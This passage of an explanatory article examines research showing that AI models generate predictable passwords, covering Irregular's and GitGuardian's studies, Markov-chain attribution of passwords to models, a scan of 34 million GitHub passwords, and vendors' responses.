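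Irregular advised developers to look for passwords that a model may have written, replace them, and review AI-generated code for others. GitGuardian recommended generating all passwords with a vault or password manager and monitoring what coding agents produce, for which it promoted its own scanner, ggshield. Such a scanner can catch a password in code, but the developer still has to replace it with one from a secure generator.

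### The companies' responses

Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News, which also contacted OpenAI but reported no reply. As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have responded publicly to Irregular's findings or announced a change to how its models generate passwords. They may have made unannounced changes, since Claude Code's behavior had already changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

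Two of the products in Irregular's demonstrations have since been withdrawn from many or all users, for reasons unrelated to passwords. Google replaced Gemini-CLI with Antigravity CLI for individual subscribers and free users on 18 June, though business customers and people with paid API keys could keep using Gemini-CLI. OpenAI moved Atlas's agent features to ChatGPT and Codex, and its announcement, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, gave 9 August as the day Atlas would stop working. Neither company's announcement mentions password generation, so it is unclear whether the replacements behave differently.

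OpenAI and Anthropic supported new ways for agents to use existing passwords. In May, 1Password (2026) announced a connection that lets OpenAI's Codex use stored credentials while keeping them out of prompts, code and the text the model processes. Nick Steele, who works on agent security at OpenAI, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that secure access to credentials was critical as developers brought agents into real work.

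A similar product for Claude followed in July. Claude requests a login, the user approves or denies it with a biometric check, and 1Password enters the password on the website, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic says on its help page that Claude can see which login it used but not the password, and warns that browser-based AI still carries risk.

These products address much of jm's concern about exposed passwords, and the approval step makes it harder to trick Claude into misusing a login. But they supply passwords the user has already stored, so an agent that sets up a new database still needs a new password and could still make one up itself.

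## The larger test of spring 2026 and the passwords found on GitHub

Passwords in the style of Claude and Gemini were already in public code when Irregular published its lists. Sky News reported that a search of GitHub, the most widely used code-sharing site, returned 113 results for `K9#mP`, a common opening in Claude's passwords, and 14 for `k9#vL`, which occurs in Gemini's. Irregular also searched for `k9#vL`, as well as `K7#mP9`, the common opening in passwords from two older Claude models, and found dozens of results, including test code and setup instructions.

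Chance can't explain that many matches, since only about one in 140 million random 16-character passwords would contain a given five-character sequence. But most of the results were harmless. According to Sky News, they came from coding agents that had written security guides, code for testing password strength, or placeholders. Irregular suspected that some of the passwords belonged to real servers or services, but it did not say how many.

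The searches would also have missed most AI-generated passwords. `K9#mP` appears in none of the 50 passwords that Irregular published from Claude Opus 4.6, and `k9#vL` in only two of the 50 from Gemini 3 Flash. Finding the others requires a method that recognizes a model's general style. Irregular suggested that such patterns could show which model had helped write a piece of code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding passwords and keys in code, tried this on a large scale in the spring.

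### GitGuardian's 8,000 passwords

GitGuardian's study probably came out in April 2026. The post is undated, but the study covers code published up to March 2026, and SecuritySenses, a security news site, lists an interview with the researcher, Gaetan Ferry, next to an item about attacks on 21–23 April.

Ferry collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models by 11 providers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the least variety, with 35% distinct passwords, or 70 in 200. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models had between 50% and 60%, and the GPT-5 family produced no duplicates. GitGuardian called these passwords "unique", which could also mean that they appeared exactly once. It probably meant distinct, because it was extending Irregular's test and Irregular used the word that way.

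The lack of duplicates from the GPT-5 models is better evidence of variety than a batch of 50 without duplicates would be, but the source could still be weak. A generator with only about 6,600 equally likely passwords would have a 5% chance of producing 200 different ones. Irregular found one duplicate among its 50 passwords from GPT-5.2. If both tests sampled the same source and produced only one duplicate between them, it would fall in the smaller batch about 6% of the time. That is unusual but not enough to prove that the conditions differed.

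Many of the distinct passwords shared long sequences. Llama 3.3 70B put `Gx#8dL` in 96% of its passwords, and Mistral Medium 3.1 put `x7#pL9` in 65%. Models from different companies also shared some sequences. For example, `#kL9` appeared in passwords from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models, at an average rate of 13%.

GitGuardian overstates how many times more common these sequences are than they would be in random passwords. Its figure for `x7#pL9`, 448 billion, is correct only if the sequence has to start at one fixed position. In a 16-character password it could start at any of 11 positions, which reduces the figure to about 41 billion. For `#kL9` GitGuardian gives 954 million, apparently because it calculated the odds for five characters instead of four. The same method gives about 10 million for four. Even with these lower figures, the passwords are far from random.

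Nearly all the models repeated a pattern of a capital letter, a digit, a symbol and a lowercase letter, with some variations. The string that Claude repeated 18 times in Irregular's test consists of four such groups, `G7$k`, `L9#m`, `Q2&x` and `P4!w`. A generator choosing uniformly at random from 70 characters would produce a 16-character password with that arrangement about once in 39 billion attempts.

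A 2025 paper, *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure*, had also found that each language model it tested had distinct patterns when generating strong passwords.

### Why the distinct share falls as a batch grows

Claude Opus 4.6 gave 60% distinct passwords in Irregular's test and 35% in GitGuardian's. The lower figure does not mean that the model was less varied in GitGuardian's test, because a password counts as distinct only the first time it appears, and more answers repeat earlier ones as a test runs longer.

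If password i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct passwords in n requests is

D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term is the chance that a particular password appears at least once. For a very common password, this chance is close to 1 after a few requests, so it barely grows as n increases.

Suppose a generator gives one favorite password 36% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly from 100 others. The table compares it with random samples taken from Irregular's own list of 50:

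| Batch size | Average distinct share, samples from Irregular's list | Expected distinct share, invented generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 72% |
| 25 | 65% | 63% |
| 50 | 60% | 57% |
| 200 | – | 37% |

The invented generator produces about 28 distinct passwords in 50 requests (Irregular found 30) and 73 in 200 (GitGuardian found 70). The real distribution is surely less regular, but the example shows that one source can produce results close to both figures.

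The share of distinct passwords can therefore be compared only between batches of the same size. GitGuardian's ranking meets that condition because every model generated 200 passwords. Comparing Irregular's 60% for Claude with GitGuardian's 50% to 60% for Qwen would wrongly suggest that Claude's passwords were at least as varied as Qwen's.

Even with equal batches, the share of distinct passwords does not measure how well an attacker's first guess would do. With 70 distinct passwords in 200, the most common one could have appeared from 3 to 131 times. GitGuardian did not publish that count or the passwords.

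### Capital G and small k

The first letters show that the two tests did not sample the same distribution. GitGuardian found that Claude Opus always started its passwords with a lowercase letter. In Irregular's batch from Opus 4.6, 30 of the 50 passwords start with a capital, usually G. If 40% of Claude's passwords started with a lowercase letter, 200 such passwords in a row would be all but impossible.

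The preferred string, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, therefore cannot have appeared among GitGuardian's 200 passwords from Opus 4.6, so an attacker who tried only that string would have guessed none of them.

A different temperature alone would not explain the change. Under Irregular's conditions, Opus 4.6 started passwords with a capital G all ten times at temperature 0.0, with any capital letter 60% of the time at 0.7, and with a capital seven times out of ten at 1.0, the highest temperature Claude allows. None of these settings came close to producing only lowercase letters. GitGuardian more likely used a different request or added a system prompt, but it published neither its prompt nor its temperature. Asking for a certain length or particular character types might be enough, given how strongly changing "generate" to "suggest" affected coding agents.

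The underlying template seems to have stayed the same after the change. GitGuardian published a few strings that its statistical model of Opus 4.6 generated in Claude's style, and they start with `k7$Lm9#Q`. No password on Irregular's list starts that way, but the opening fits the template that 46 of the list's 50 passwords share. Because the strings came from the statistical model, they are only indirect evidence of what Claude wrote.

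### How a Markov chain recognizes a model

The statistical model is a Markov chain, which predicts each character from the one before it. To build one, a program goes through a set of passwords and counts which characters follow which. An invented training set of four short passwords, `k7#m`, `k7$m`, `k9#m` and `G7#m`, gives these probabilities:

| Current character | Next character |
|---|---|
| (start) | `k` 3/4, `G` 1/4 |
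| `k` | `7` 2/3, `9` 1/3 |
| `G` | `7` always |
| `7` | `#` 2/3, `$` 1/3 |
| `9` | `#` always |
| `#` or `$` | `m` always |

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole password. For `k7#m` this is 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. The password `G7$m` was not in the training set, but the chain gives it a probability of 1/4 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/12. If four characters were drawn at random from a set of 70, any particular string would have a probability of about one in 24 million. The chain can therefore detect a new password in a familiar style, which a search for a fixed fragment cannot do. A practical version also gives a small probability to steps that were not in the training set, so that one unfamiliar character does not rule a password out.

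GitGuardian built separate chains for selected models and for providers, plus a general chain from the whole collection. To identify a password's source, one can score the password with each chain and see which gives it the highest probability. On a second set of AI-generated passwords, the chains identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time among 40 models and about 9% among 11 providers. The chains often confused similar models, as expected when several share sequences such as `#kL9`.

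The result is impressive for a method that looks back only one character. Such a chain cannot capture Claude's tendency to avoid using a character twice, and one of the strings that GitGuardian's Opus 4.6 chain generated contains repeats. It also cannot capture the fact that a password starting with G almost always continues through the same seven characters. A model that looks back further might do better. These chains can also rank guesses, so an attacker could try a language model's most likely passwords first.

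### 28,000 passwords out of 34 million

GitGuardian then applied the chains to 34 million passwords that its monitoring system had observed on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classified about 28,000 of them, or 0.08%, as AI-generated.

| Provider | Passwords attributed to it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
| Qwen | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
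| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta | 1,498 | 5% |
| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

The ranking reflects how recognizable each provider's passwords are as well as how many people use them. Claude's repetitive passwords are easy to identify, and GitGuardian's average confidence in the Anthropic attributions was 92%. OpenAI's more varied passwords are more likely to be missed. GitGuardian left out xAI, whose models often wrote passwords like `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`, because a chain trained on them would also flag weak passwords written by people. For the same reason, the scan would probably have missed the disguised "Postgres" password that Irregular got from a coding agent.

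Most of the 28,000 passwords were in JSON files, a common format for data and settings. About 1,800 .env files contained at least one. Programs read their settings from .env files, often including live passwords and encryption keys, so a password there is more likely to be in use than one in a security guide. GitGuardian's example is a database password, `Kx9mP2vQ8nR5tY7w`. It shares the sequence `9mP2v` with the MariaDB password that Irregular had obtained from an agent. About one in 76 million random strings of 16 letters and digits would contain that sequence.

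A second example was the default password for machines created with Terraform, the case that Trail of Bits had warned about in 2024.

Some of the passwords appeared in the connection details of databases and web services, which GitGuardian took as a sign that people use chatbots as password generators. It acknowledged that a coding agent could have configured those services. As evidence that agents also write passwords on their own, it pointed to 41 commits (recorded changes to code) that named Claude as co-author, out of 8,700 that contained a password attributed to Anthropic. Developers can turn the co-author label off, so the true number may be much higher. The 41 commits are about 0.5% of the total, and GitGuardian did not say how often the label appears on other commits that contain passwords. Without that comparison, the 41 commits show that agents sometimes publish such passwords,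 but they don't show whether the chains are good at finding commits by Claude.

GitGuardian concluded that the problem "is not widespread". The passwords appeared at a steady rate of about 1,500 a week. For comparison, its annual report, *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. That full-year total is smaller than the 34 million passwords in the five-month scan, so the two studies must have counted differently. The report also found that commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets at twice the usual rate, but this covers secrets of every kind, most of which no model would have invented.

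### How many of the 28,000 are real

GitGuardian gave no false-alarm rate, and with so many passwords to check, even a low rate would matter. If the method wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 10,000, the scan would have produced about 3,400 false alarms, or 12% of the 28,000. At one in 2,000, it would have produced about 17,000 false alarms, well over half of the total.

The thresholds were meant to be conservative. A password apparently had to pass three tests, with a confidence above 75% from a model's chain and from a provider's chain, and a perplexity below 100 on the general chain. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a chain finds each character on average. For a password of n characters with probability P, it is

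P^(−1/n)

A perplexity limit of 100 is stricter than it sounds. A chain that treated all 94 keyboard characters as equally likely would give every password a perplexity of 94, but a trained chain usually gives random passwords a higher one because they contain many steps that are unlikely under that chain. GitGuardian found that the general chain was on average half as "surprised" by AI-generated passwords as by random or ordinary ones. This average does not show how many ordinary passwords fall below the limit, though GitGuardian could have counted them in the sets it used for the comparison.

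The confidence figures do not settle whether an AI model generated a password either. If they only compare AI models with one another, as seems likely, 92% confidence in Anthropic means the password looks much more like Claude's than like Qwen's. A person's password could also get a high score if it happened to resemble one model's passwords more than the others'.

Another possible source of error is that some of the 34 million strings were not passwords. Many access keys have a recognizable format, but a password can be almost any string, and GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* calls passwords "notoriously difficult to detect" with conventional programming.

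GitGuardian also did not report testing whether any of the 28,000 passwords still worked. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories in which the researchers tried each candidate credential with the service that had issued it and counted only those the service accepted. Database passwords are harder to test this way because they may belong to a server that outsiders cannot reach, or to no server at all. GitGuardian does test credentials in other research. Its *What Five Months of the Enterprise Good Samaritan Program Taught Us* reports that 62% of the valid credentials it had found from 1,588 companies still worked. There is no such figure for the AI-generated passwords, so the 28,000 include an unknown number of examples and placeholders like those in the February searches.

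The count may also be too low. The chains matched 35% of the passwords in GitGuardian's test to the wrong provider, and a strict confidence limit discards many passwords that a model wrote. The scan also covered only public code, while most companies keep their code private.

GitGuardian sells scanners, so it had little commercial reason to play the problem down. Its conclusion that the problem is not widespread therefore deserves more trust than an alarming one would. SecuritySenses presents the findings as "a warning for teams adopting AI coding agents", which is more alarming than the post itself. The missing prompt, settings and error rate are a greater weakness than GitGuardian's commercial interest, because without them outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge the count.

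GitHub has since made it harder to publish passwords by accident. In October, it added an AI detector that checks code for exposed passwords before a developer uploads it (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*). The detector could keep an AI-generated password out of public view, but it wouldn't make the password harder to guess.

### Models released since

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable password test of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. GitGuardian's research posts through November are mainly about leaked credentials and attacks on software developers, and none reports a repeat of the password study with newer models.

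The older results poorly predict the exact passwords these models would write. No password on Irregular's list from Opus 4.6 starts with `K7#mP9`, the common opening in passwords from the previous version. Chains trained on the models of early 2026 might therefore miss passwords from their successors, and repeating the GitHub scan would require collecting new passwords first.
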